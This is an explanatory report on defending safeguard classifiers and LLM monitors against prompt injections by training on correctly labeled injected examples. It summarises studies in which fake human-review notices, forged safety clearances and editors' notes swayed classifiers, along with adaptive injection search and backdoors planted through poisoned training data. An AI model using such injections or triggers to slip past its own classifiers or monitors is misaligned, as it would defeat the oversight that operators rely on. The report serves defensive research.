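# Training Safeguard Classifiers on Correctly Labeled Examples That Contain Prompt Injections

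## How text inside a message can change a safeguard classifier's verdict

A safeguard classifier is a model that labels messages to or from an AI system as harmful or harmless, so that the system's operator can block the harmful ones. AI companies use such classifiers to keep people from getting a chatbot's help with, for instance, biological weapons. But the person who wants to get past the classifier also writes the text it judges, and can add words meant for the classifier, such as a false note that somebody has already approved the message. A *prompt injection against the classifier* is text inside the judged content that tries to dictate or sway the verdict. One remedy is to add injections to some of the classifier's training examples, both harmful and harmless, while keeping every label correct. How much this can help depends on why injections work and how often they do.

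### From a score to a verdict

Some safeguard classifiers receive only the user's message, and others receive only the AI system's reply. The exchange classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) receive the reply together with the conversation around it, which makes it harder to hide harmful content in a reply that looks innocent alone. (Constitutional classifiers are a kind of safeguard classifier from Anthropic, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and prohibited content.) In all of these designs, an outsider wrote part of the input or can influence what it contains.

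The classifier outputs a score, here a number between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely harmful. It flags every input that scores above a threshold the operator picks. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier wrongly flags. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful test inputs that it fails to flag. Operators often set the threshold to match the false positive rate they can tolerate. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds that flagged 1% of about 5,000 harmless queries.

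A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones. The classifier evaluates each harmful message twice, once as written and once inside an *injection template*, which is reusable injected text with a slot for any query.

| Threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages missed, as written | Harmful messages missed, inside the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
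| 0.40 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 4 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the injection gets 25 more harmful messages through. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches some of them but adds 40 false alarms. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate. A classifier that flags everything, for example, has an attack success rate of zero. Some researchers calculate the attack success rate using only the harmful messages that the classifier catches when nobody attacks it, which here would give 25 of 90, or 28%, instead of 35%.

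### Jailbreaks, injections and injection detectors

An injection against the classifier is different from a jailbreak of the main model, which is a prompt that gets the chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. Someone who wants a harmful answer from a guarded system needs both, since the chatbot must comply and the classifier must not flag the exchange. Bowers and colleagues, however, count injections as a kind of jailbreak. In computer security, "prompt injection" often refers to hijacking AI agents. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an attacker who plants malicious instructions in data that an agent may process, such as emails or websites. Those instructions are meant to make the agent do something, whereas an injection against a safeguard classifier only has to change the label it assigns.

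Unlike a harmful-content classifier, an injection detector looks for injected instructions, whether or not anything harmful comes with them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested one model of each kind, both from Meta. Llama Guard 3, the harmful-content classifier, flagged 30% of the tool outputs with injected instructions. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, an injection detector, flagged 64% of them, at a threshold that also flagged 5% of the clean outputs. The same Prompt Guard model flagged only 16% of plainly harmful requests.

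A sentence that falsely described the input as a training example made Llama Guard 3, a harm classifier, miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before. The same sentence raised the share of injections flagged by Prompt Guard 2, an injection detector, from 66% to 100%. If a harmless question has an injection pasted around it, the injection detector should flag it but the harm classifier should not.

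### One stream for instructions and data

Many safeguard classifiers are language models. In the simplest design, the developer writes an instruction to decide whether a message is harmful, pastes the message beneath it, and uses the probability the model gives to the answer "harmful" as the score. The model receives the instruction and message as a single sequence, and every word in it can affect that probability. Current language models enforce no security boundary between the instruction and the message, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*.

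The term "prompt injection" refers to an older database problem, in which a visitor could type database commands into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers solved it with parameterized queries, which keep the visitor's data separate from the command so that the database never interprets the data as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that a language model makes no such distinction internally. A developer can put markers around the message, but the model receives them as text in the same stream.

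A classifier also has to use the text around a request as evidence when judging it. A question about the symptoms of a poison is probably harmless in a first-aid course but suspicious after a question about hiding the poison in food. However, a dishonest user can supply harmless-looking context as easily as an honest one.

### False claims of human review

Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to several early versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, along with internal documentation and the classifiers' scores. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found that annotations falsely claiming human review could "bypass classifier detection entirely".

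Anthropic gives no success rate. NIST's notice, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirms the joint work but doesn't describe the finding, so the details come only from Anthropic. Still, the company is reporting a flaw in its own product, which is some reason to believe it.

Anthropic adds that it has patched the weakness but does not explain how. It may have retrained the classifier on examples containing injections, but it could also have removed suspicious annotations before classification or changed the system around the classifier. It restructured its safeguard architecture in response to a different finding by the same testers, a jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations. OpenAI received more than a dozen vulnerability reports from UK AISI and responded to some with product fixes, some with changes in policy enforcement, and others with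 focused training of its classifiers.

### How often injections succeed

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, though for news topics rather than harm. They gave five text classification systems 200 articles to sort into world news, sports, business, or science and technology. For each article, they picked a wrong topic at random and tried to make the system choose it, using five kinds of injected text in three positions. In their running example, a system labels a sports article Sports with probability 1.00. When the article ends with a false note that editors have verified it as world news, the system assigns 0.80 to World and 0.20 to Sports.

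Yao and colleagues call such a switch to the attacker's label a hijack. They counted only calls where the system had not already chosen the attacker's label for the clean article. Over all fifteen attacked versions, between 15% and 54% of these calls ended in a hijack, depending on the system.

One of the five systems, an encoder that only scores whether a text supports a given statement, has no instructions for an attacker to override. Yet 30% of its eligible calls were hijacked, and in a later run the false editors' note alone switched 49% of them. The note seems to act as false evidence about the topic. If so, separating instructions from data would not be enough, because the note is part of the data.

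Yao and colleagues tested whether low confidence can reveal a hijack. Their alarm goes off when the top probability falls below a threshold, set so that at most 5% of clean articles trigger it. On four of the five systems, a hijacked answer was less confident than a clean one roughly 86–90% of the time. But keeping false alarms that rare required a low threshold, 0.62–0.70 on the three systems that the researchers reached through a provider's API, so a hijacked answer with a confidence of 0.80 doesn't trigger the alarm. On those three systems, the alarm missed 51–70% of the hijacks that the plain note caused, though these figures are very uncertain, with intervals that run from 21% to 100%.

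When the note included one more sentence that called the label certain and asked for full probability, the alarm missed 99–100% of the hijacks on the same three systems. The share of eligible articles hijacked also rose from 21–60% to 99–100%. Checking with a second model did not help, because another of the three models, given the same article and note, picked the same wrong label almost every time. The injected text changes both the label and the confidence, so a safeguard that sends only its unsure verdicts to a human reviewer could fail in the same way. Yao and colleagues suggest this could happen with guardrails but did not test it.

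Li and colleagues did test harm detection, and their first results look far more reassuring. They gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to five GPT and GLM language models and to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for questions the developer defines in advance. Their generic injections included orders to ignore the question, claims to be a researcher, and a false safety approval, which closely resembles the false human review that defeated Anthropic's early classifiers. No injection got more than 6% of the flagged requests through. Even that 6% may reflect random variation rather than the injections, because the five language models changed their decisions on 4.8–8.6% of the clean inputs when Li and colleagues sent them again.

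The two studies differ in several ways, and no experiment separates them all. A reader has little reason to doubt an editors' note about an article's topic, whereas a note that calls a harmful request safe appears next to the request that contradicts it. Yao and colleagues' prompts never told a model to disregard instructions in the input. Li and colleagues used questions with written criteria, one of which was whether the message tries to get the assistant to ignore its instructions, so a crude injection may have counted as a reason to flag. The studies also defined success differently. A hijack needs only a change in the most probable label, but a harmful request got through only when the judge no longer flagged it for either blocking or review. The studies also used different models.

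The task probably explains much of the gap, because Li and colleagues found a similar gap using the same model for both tasks. Forged fields stating that an earlier check had cleared the content got none of the harmful requests past Jev. On phishing emails, where a judge must weigh sender, links and tone together, two such forgeries got 19% and 24% of previously flagged emails past Jev. Forged fields that claimed only authority, such as an administrator's approval, got 3–5% through.

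Some attacks also weakened harm detection. The strongest attack on harmful requests added a sentence asking only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing. With that sentence added, GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had flagged before, GPT-5.6 Sol 54%, the GLM models 15–28% and Jev 9%. The sentence arguably changes the request more than it misrepresents it, and Li and colleagues point out that passing such a message is not necessarily a mistake, since an answer that gives only the reasons does little harm. They did not measure what a chatbot would have written in reply.

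They also tried an *adaptive attacker*, someone who revises an attack in response to how the defense behaves. Their automated search added phrases from a pool of nine and kept those that moved the judge toward passing the request, using at most eight queries per request. The search succeeded on 11 of the 50 requests nearest the threshold against GPT-6 Astra and on 5 against Jev, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the phrases had almost no effect when used alone.

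Li and colleagues did not include Llama Guard 3 or Prompt Guard 2 in their attacks on harmful requests, because neither model can answer the set of questions they used. Yao and colleagues tested no dedicated safety classifier. Neither study therefore measures how a classifier trained for harm detection performs when someone wraps a harmful request in an injection. The closest result is Llama Guard's 62% on phishing, a task outside its main purpose.

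All of these attacks work on a finished classifier, through the message alone. *Data poisoning* happens earlier, when someone deliberately tampers with training data to change what a model learns. Poisoned data can leave a *backdoor*, a hidden exception that appears only when a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. A message containing the trigger can look like another injection, but the classifier has learned to let messages with that phrase through. Testers who do not know the phrase have no obvious way to find it.

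## How the training data are augmented, and why the labels must stay correct

Developers can also use the training data to make a classifier harder to manipulate. *Data augmentation* means training on altered versions of examples, such as translations or paraphrases, so that the classifier labels them the same way as the originals. Here, developers alter a training query by placing it inside an injection template. The resulting *injected example* keeps the label that the query alone deserves.

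### From labeled queries to a tested classifier

Bowers and colleagues followed this procedure in one part of their study, using up to about 33,000 labeled queries from a separate project by two members of the team, Faizan Ali and Jerry Wei. In that project, a language model extracts rules from a constitution and writes dangerous and harmless queries for each rule, varying the writer's expertise, the tone and the kind of information requested. Some of the harmless queries contain pathogen names or laboratory terms, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat technical language alone as a sign of harm. A last step removes near-duplicates.

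Injected examples do the same job for injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote a set of templates. Bowers and colleagues put 1% of the harmful queries and 1% of the harmless ones into them without changing any label. For a harmless query, the change could look like this:

| Version | What the classifier receives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Before | "How long do live yogurt cultures keep in a refrigerator?" | Harmless |
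| After | A made-up system notice claiming that earlier safety checks cleared the message, then the same question | Harmless |

The same notice could appear around a request for help with growing a dangerous pathogen, and that example would keep the label "harmful". The classifier has to use the question itself to label both examples correctly, because believing the notice or treating it as a sign of harm would get one of them wrong.

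Bowers and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, on the resulting set. The harmless queries used for their 1% threshold were biology questions from chat logs, medical exams and similar sources. Exam questions rarely contain injections, so a classifier could meet the 1% limit on these queries and still flag far more of the harmless messages that do contain one. Bowers and colleagues put only harmful queries into their test templates. To check for this problem, a developer would also have to put harmless test queries into templates and count those false alarms separately.

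Those test templates came from a different model, Claude Opus 4.5. If the test had reused the training templates, a classifier could have done well by memorizing their wording. Two models from the same company may still write similar injections, so this is a fairly mild test of how well the classifier generalizes to unfamiliar attacks.

### Why the rates have to match

A classifier trained in the usual way learns to estimate how probable each label is for a given text. The effect of a template is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "harmful" divided by the probability of "harmless". Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of harm, and higher values mean a higher chance. By Bayes' rule,

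log( P(harmful | query, template) / P(harmless | query, template) )
= log( P(harmful | query) / P(harmless | query) )
+ log( P(template | query, harmful) / P(template | query, harmless) )

The first term on the right is the estimate for the query alone. The second compares how often the template appears around such a query when it is harmful and when it is harmless. If a developer attaches templates at random and at the same rate in both classes, the fraction in the second term is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The template then carries no information about the label, so the best estimate is the one for the query alone.

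For example, suppose a training set has 5,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless queries, and a template is added to 1% of each class. Then 50 harmful and 150 harmless queries contain the template. A quarter of these are harmful, the same share as in the whole set, so the presence of the template is not evidence that a query is harmful or harmless.

Suppose the developer attaches templates to 1% of the harmful queries but only 0.01% of the harmless ones, or one or two examples. The fraction is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. If the classifier gives a question a 1% chance of being harmful on its own, it now gives the same question about a 50% chance inside a template. Such a classifier could easily flag a harmless article that quotes an injection to explain how it works.

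Equal counts would not solve this. With 50 injected examples in each class, the rates are 1% for harmful queries and 0.33% for harmless ones, so the fraction is 3 and the template still counts toward harm. The rates also have to match for each kind of template. If all the fake system notices were put around harmful queries and all the fake research credentials around harmless ones, the classifier would learn to treat notices as evidence of harm and, worse, credentials as evidence of harmlessness.

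This augmentation depends on correct labels. If a developer labeled every injected example harmful, on the grounds that honest people don't write injections, no harmless example would contain a template. The classifier would then learn to label any text with a template harmful, so it would detect injections instead of harm. Labeling harmful injected examples harmless would teach it to follow the injection.

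A template can also make a label wrong by changing what the message asks for. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, checked for this when they altered harmful prompts for their tests. They used a model that answers harmful requests to answer both versions, and dropped an altered prompt if its answer no longer overlapped enough with the original's. They also used an automated attack generator to produce training data. It improved an early version of their classifiers, but some of its supposedly benign examples came too close to the prohibited categories. They left its data out of a later version because it added noise.

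The formula describes an ideal classifier with unlimited examples. A real one might be trained on only 200 injected examples, which may not be enough to remove any weight that the language model it starts from already gives to official-looking notices. The formula also doesn't determine the classifier's output for a template unlike any in the training set. Such a template has a rate of zero in both classes, so the fraction is zero divided by zero, and the output depends on how the network generalizes.

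### Should an injection count against a message?

In real traffic, an injection is probably evidence of bad intent, because few people with an innocent question have a reason to tell a classifier how to judge it. If injections were 100 times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones, it would be correct to add 4.6 to the log-odds that an ambiguous request containing one is harmful. A classifier trained on data where injections are equally common in both classes does not use that evidence.

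But because harmful messages are rare, an injection is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. If 100 out of a million messages are harmful, and 1% of the harmful messages and 0.01% of the harmless ones contain an injection, then injections appear in one harmful message and about 100 harmless ones. The harmless ones might come from security researchers, students, or people who pasted in a web page without noticing the injection. Raising the classifier's threshold would avoid flagging some of these, but it would also let through harmful messages that contain no injection. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it would change as attackers adapted.

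Zero seems the better target for a clearly harmless question when the classifier can read both the question and the injection, because a false notice above the question doesn't make it harmful. An operator who cares about injections can also run an injection detector and decide separately what to do with the messages it flags.

There is a stronger reason to lean toward flagging when the added text hides the request. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication with the chatbot, and instructed it to flag anyone teaching the chatbot a cipher, whatever the content. Their output classifier saw only the reply, so it could not judge one written in code. This approach also blocks people who teach the chatbot a cipher for a puzzle.

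The cipher rule probably caused few extra refusals on ordinary traffic. The early prototype refused about 44% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, but its developers had put robustness first throughout the design, including the thresholds. A later version, which still had the cipher rule, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Training a classifier to favor flagging readable injections could have a larger or smaller effect than the cipher rule, depending on how many harmless messages contain such injections.

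### False alarms from trigger words

Even a small imbalance in the training data can cause many false alarms. In *PIGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an injection detector to reduce false alarms from *trigger words*, such as "ignore", which are common in injections but also appear in innocent sentences. Their test set, NotInject, contains 339 harmless sentences with one to three trigger words each.

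In the preprint *InjecGuard* (2024), Li and Liu show how their detector changed as they added training data. They first added 435 injections in formats that were rare in the original data, such as emails and CSV files, with no harmless counterparts. Then they added harmless sentences full of suspicious words.

| Training data | NotInject sentences correctly passed | Injections detected |
|---|---|---|
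| Basic set | 75% | 70% |
| Plus 435 injections | 64% | 76% |
| Plus 435 injections and 500 harmless sentences | 75% | 81% |
| Plus 435 injections and 1,000 harmless sentences | 87% | 77% |
| Plus 435 injections and 2,000 harmless sentences | 93% | 71% |

The 435 injections made up less than 3% of all the injections in the training data, yet they caused 37 more false alarms on the 339 sentences. To find the words responsible, Li and Liu gave the detector every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any flagged token pointed to a bias. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then wrote harmless sentences around the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch. When they instead continued training the existing detector, it passed only 68% of the sentences in NotInject.

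Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 2,000 prevented more false alarms but also let more injections through. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same tests, so the detector would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

These results support adding attack-like text to harmless training examples, but they don't test adding actual injections. PIGuard's added sentences contain suspicious words but no injections. An example with a complete injection couldn't be labeled harmless, because an injection detector is supposed to flag it.

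Later work suggests that trigger words cause only some of the false alarms. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested several other injection detectors. One from the company ProtectAI flagged 13.8% of ordinary harmless texts but 53.9% of the NotInject sentences with three trigger words. It still flagged 23.8% of those sentences after the trigger words were removed. For a commercial detector from Lakera, removing the words only reduced false alarms from 58.5% to 47.7%, so something else about the sentences must have caused the remaining ones. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest training on harmless examples that look like attacks, which is similar to training on injected harmless examples. They leave this to future work and say the effect on detection is unclear.

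Harm classifiers seem to be less affected by trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false positive rate of Granite, the most affected classifier, rose from 1.8% on NotInject sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% on those with three. Two others, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, stayed below 4%. This makes sense, since words like "ignore" have little to do with whether a request is dangerous. But a harm classifier trained on data where injections appear almost only around harmful queries could still learn to associate such words with harm.

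### Augmentation since the first constitutional classifiers

The first constitutional classifiers, from January 2025, already used label-preserving augmentation. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased their synthetic examples, varied the system prompts, applied known jailbreak techniques, and combined these changes. The training data for their prototype included altered versions of both harmful and harmless examples. In a later experiment, classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same false positive rate when the training data included more kinds of alteration. Sharma and colleagues don't report how often they applied each alteration in each class, and they withheld some details for security, so it is unclear whether their jailbreak templates were neutral in the sense of the formula.

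They also found that training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch harmful messages. Adding synthetic examples of the topics that their constitution permits improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already included other harmless text. This is probably because a classifier that gives lower scores to harmless questions about chemistry can use a lower threshold without raising more false alarms, and so catch more harmful messages.

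A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* added two-stage classifiers and probes (small classifiers that take the main model's internal activations as input) alongside the exchange classifiers. In April 2026, Bowers and colleagues used injection templates at equal rates, but they did so to study tampered training data, not to test the method for its own sake. They thought it plausible that a constitutional classifier's training data would contain injections anyway.

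## What the experiments found

Bowers and colleagues tested whether adding injected examples could mask a side effect of tampering. An insider who plants a backdoor may also make the classifier worse at catching other attacks, and a company that noticed the drop would probably not deploy it. The study therefore compares classifiers with and without a backdoor. Its results for injected examples come from backdoored classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence of how much such examples would help an ordinary classifier.

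### Injected examples in tampered training data

The classifiers had to detect questions from users seeking to cause biological harm. Bowers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. Where the original model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, the fine-tuned model multiplies it by

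W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Training so few numbers takes little compute, so a small team can train the same classifier many times with slightly different data.

Bowers and colleagues ran three trials for every setting. In each trial they randomly chose which examples to tamper with and, when they used only part of the roughly 33,000 training examples, which ones to include. They picked the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, by testing on adversarial queries without templates. Their robustness results cover the full training set and half of it, about 16,500 examples, because the untampered classifiers were most robust at those sizes. With templates on 1% of each class, the full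 set contained about 330 injected examples and the half set about 165.

The test used harmful queries on their own and inside two sets of templates from Opus 4.5. The generic templates contain text that someone might aim at any guarded chatbot, such as an invented record of passed safety checks. The targeted templates refer to the classifier's job, for example with a claim that the query is a research test that the classifier must let through.

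When the training data contained no injected examples, backdoored classifiers clearly missed more of the queries in both sets of templates. They showed no such pattern on harmful queries without a template. This is probably because the trigger looks somewhat like an injection. The tampered data taught the classifier to accept harmful queries that contain one official-sounding notice, and the classifier may have partly generalized this to other notices.

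Adding injected examples lowered the attack success rate on the templated queries again, but the backdoor itself still worked. With the full training set, the rate often fell to the level of the untampered classifier. Bowers and colleagues call the effect unreliable, and each setting had only three trials, so "often" refers to a fairly small number of classifiers.

The number of injected examples may explain why the full training set is singled out, since the half set had half as many. But the half set also had fewer ordinary examples, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

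### The missing comparison

A full test of injected examples would need four kinds of classifier, and Bowers and colleagues report results for three of them.

| Training data | Without injected examples | With injected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | Baseline | No result reported |
| Tampered | More templated queries missed than at baseline | Fewer missed again, often as few as at baseline |

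Bowers and colleagues did not measure how much injected examples help an untampered classifier. Suppose an untampered classifier misses 10% of the harmful queries in templates, a backdoored one misses 25%, and a backdoored one trained with injected examples misses 11%. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that the researchers often saw. Training the untampered classifier with injected examples might reduce its misses to 4%, if it had still been giving false notices some weight. Its misses might also stay at 10%, if the injected examples only corrected what the tampered data had taught.

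False claims of human review got past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which suggests that a classifier can rely too much on notices even when nobody has tampered with its data. This gives some reason to expect that training on correctly labeled injections would help, and so a reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be.

Bowers and colleagues also doubt that injected examples would preserve robustness so well if the trigger had looked less like an injection. Training on examples with false notices can teach a classifier to ignore false notices, but it is not obvious how this would fix a different weakness, such as one to requests in code.

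A smaller follow-up used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Anthropic's internal training data for a classifier that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On Anthropic's easy and hard sets of jailbreaks, neither of the two backdoored classifiers missed many more attacks than the untampered one. The added examples were harmful queries with altered versions of the secret trigger, correctly labeled harmful, and they had no harmless counterparts. Because the earlier experiments added a different kind of example, the follow-up does not directly replicate them.

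The follow-up can't isolate the effect of those examples either, because both backdoored classifiers were trained on them. Bowers and colleagues also ran only one trial per setting.

### Injections elsewhere in the conversation

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) studied whether training a model on one classification task makes it better at others. They were mainly interested in *monitors*, models that read what an AI agent has done and decide whether any of it was dangerous. Fabien Roger also worked on the tampering study, but this experiment involved no tampering.

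The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with LoRA to answer 1 for yes or 0 for no. The score is the probability the model assigns to 1, divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0. One training task was to recognize users who want help with cyber harm, such as breaking into an account. Language models wrote 53,333 conversations for this task, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded them all. Filtering by grade left 46,623.

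For the injection experiment, Martin and Roger put automatically generated injections into the users' messages in the cyber data. They then tested the models on BashBench, a set of transcripts in which AI agents work on coding tasks and some also do something dangerous that nobody requested, and put similar injections into the AI's messages. The test therefore differed from the training in the question the model had to answer, the kind of text, and the position of the injections.

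Martin and Roger measured performance with the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The untrained model was very vulnerable to the injections. Training on cyber data with injections made it more robust to them on BashBench, even though the data included no agent transcripts.

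The size of the benefit from training with injections depended on the learning rate. At some rates, training without injections performed nearly as well, but training with them worked well across a wider range of rates. So the injected data seem to have made a good result easier to reach, more than they improved the best result. This is still useful, because a developer can't tune the learning rate on attacks that nobody has tried yet.

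Training on examples without injections still helps against injections, perhaps partly because the model gets better at the task. On transcripts without injections, training on cyber conversations alone gave 75% of the improvement that Martin and Roger got by training directly on agent transcripts.

Another possible explanation for the robustness is a failure that Martin and Roger call "sticking". After training a model to detect harmful requests, they showed it similar requests and asked whether the user was French. The model kept answering yes to the harmful ones, although it had answered the question correctly before training. A model that is less responsive to its actual instructions might also be less responsive to injected ones. If this guess is right, some of the robustness comes from a failure that developers would otherwise want to fix. They largely removed sticking by training the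 model on general instructions afterwards.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can also hide an important kind of failure. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, a dangerous transcript scores 0.90 and a harmless one scores 0.40. If injections lower these scores to 0.50 and 0.10, the dangerous transcript still ranks higher, so the AUC doesn't change, but the monitor no longer flags that transcript. Martin and Roger's result shows that training helped the models rank transcripts correctly despite injections. An operator with a fixed threshold would also need to know the attack success rate and the false positive rate.

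The training may also have differed from the augmentation that Bowers and colleagues used. Martin and Roger describe their data as harmful cyber requests augmented with injections, but don't say whether they also added injections to harmless requests. If they added them only to harmful ones, the model could have learned to treat an injection as a sign of harm.

### A judge that accepted empty answers

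The clearest comparison comes from an experiment on grading answers, a task with no harmful content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that receive a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and decide whether the answers match. Developers use these judges in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained gets a reward for every answer the judge accepts.

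The problem appeared when one such training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing short stock phrases that announced a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted about 90% of these phrases. Zhao and colleagues then found that a single punctuation mark or even a blank space could fool many judges, including commercial models.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues started from a public set of 160,000 graded answers. They randomly chose 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve each one step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task and introduces the solution. They labeled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers. These labels are almost always correct because a first sentence rarely contains the result.

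Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples and called the new judge Master-RM-7B. The best baseline is Multi-sub RM, which another team fine-tuned from the same model on only the original 160,000 examples. The test used five sets of questions and ten empty answers, none of which appeared in the added training data. They call an accepted empty answer a false positive, but the equivalent error in a safeguard classifier is a missed harmful message.

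| Judge | Fine-tuning data | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for any empty answer on any question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 original examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | The same plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement over the untuned model, reducing the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added examples removed most of what remained, almost entirely on one set of questions, NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four sets, Multi-sub RM already accepted no more than 0.1% on average.

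On NaturalReasoning, with 5,000 questions and ten empty answers, one judge made roughly 2,600 mistakes and the other about 350. That difference is too large to be an accident of which questions were in the test. But the comparison involves just one judge of each kind, trained by different teams, so other details of the training could explain part of the difference. Master-RM-32B, a larger version with the same added examples, accepted 0.8% on average, which is more than the smaller version did.

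All 20,000 added examples had the same label, so the judge could have learned to reject too many answers. Zhao and colleagues checked for this on 500 ordinary answers that five of them had graded by majority vote. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Master-RM-7B scored 0.90 and Multi-sub RM 0.91. On a public test of judges, Master-RM-7B was slightly less accurate than Multi-sub RM (94.45% against 95.00%), but more accurate on the harder version (84.40% against 82.50%). The added examples don't seem to have made Master-RM-7B noticeably worse at ordinary grading.

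One label was enough here because the added text was the whole answer, and an answer that is only an introduction is wrong for any question. Injected examples need both labels because the correct label depends on the query inside the template.

Zhao and colleagues say the protection extends to attacks the judge has not seen, and their ten test answers partly support this. But those answers were short, generic phrases and symbols, much like the sentences in the training data. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later tested a much larger collection of misleading answers. At least one of them fooled Master-RM on about 2–10% of questions, depending on the question set, and Multi-sub RM on 2–11%, so the 20,000 added examples made almost no difference against that collection.

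### How the three results compare

Zhao and colleagues come closest to showing how added examples affect a model trained on untampered data, because their baseline used the same starting model and the original data. But their judge had an easier task. It had to learn that an empty answer is wrong, whereas a safeguard classifier given an injection has to recognize a harmful request while ignoring the false notice next to it.

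Martin and Roger compared training with and without real injections. Of these experiments, only theirs showed that the benefit can carry over to another position in the conversation and another kind of harm. Bowers and colleagues tested the method this report covers, applying templates at equal rates to harmful and harmless queries, but showed only that it often repaired damage from tampering.

In both experiments without tampering, ordinary training provided much of the robustness. If harm classifiers behave the same way, injected examples may add little when the classifier already has good training data and a well-chosen learning rate. They would help more when the learning rate is poor, or when the classifier has learned from its data to rely on official-sounding notices.

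## What the added examples do not protect against

The experiments on added examples all measured robustness against attacks that researchers had prepared beforehand, but an adaptive attacker can write new attacks and keep revising them. A developer also can't tell from good results on these tests whether anyone has tampered with the training data.

### Why a fixed test can't predict what a person will find

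An attack success rate is an average over the attacks in the test, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a classifier misses a harmful request in 2% of the test templates. If a person tries 50 templates and each has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

Real attempts are not independent. The chance would be lower if the 50 templates were near-copies, and higher if the person learned from each failure.

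If none of 100 randomly chosen injection templates works in a test, the true success rate for templates from the same generator could still be about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The test puts no statistical limit on the success rate of templates from any other source. Adding templates from a second model covers only the kinds of templates that model tends to produce.

An attacker can gain more by revising an attack than by making more attempts. Several of the phrases in Li and colleagues' automated search had almost no effect alone, so a fixed test that tried each phrase separately would have given little indication that combinations of them were effective.

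Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets were fixed, whereas real red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) revise and optimize their attacks. Red-teamers might have found losses of robustness that the fixed sets did not reveal. Similarly, a classifier that recovered on prepared templates after training on injected examples may still fail against a persistent attacker.

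Anthropic says the prototype of its first constitutional classifiers withstood thousands of hours of red teaming by people looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful questions. In its announcement, Anthropic also reports similar robustness for the updated version, which refused far fewer harmless requests, but that result comes from synthetic evaluations. By contrast, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026).

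### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar data

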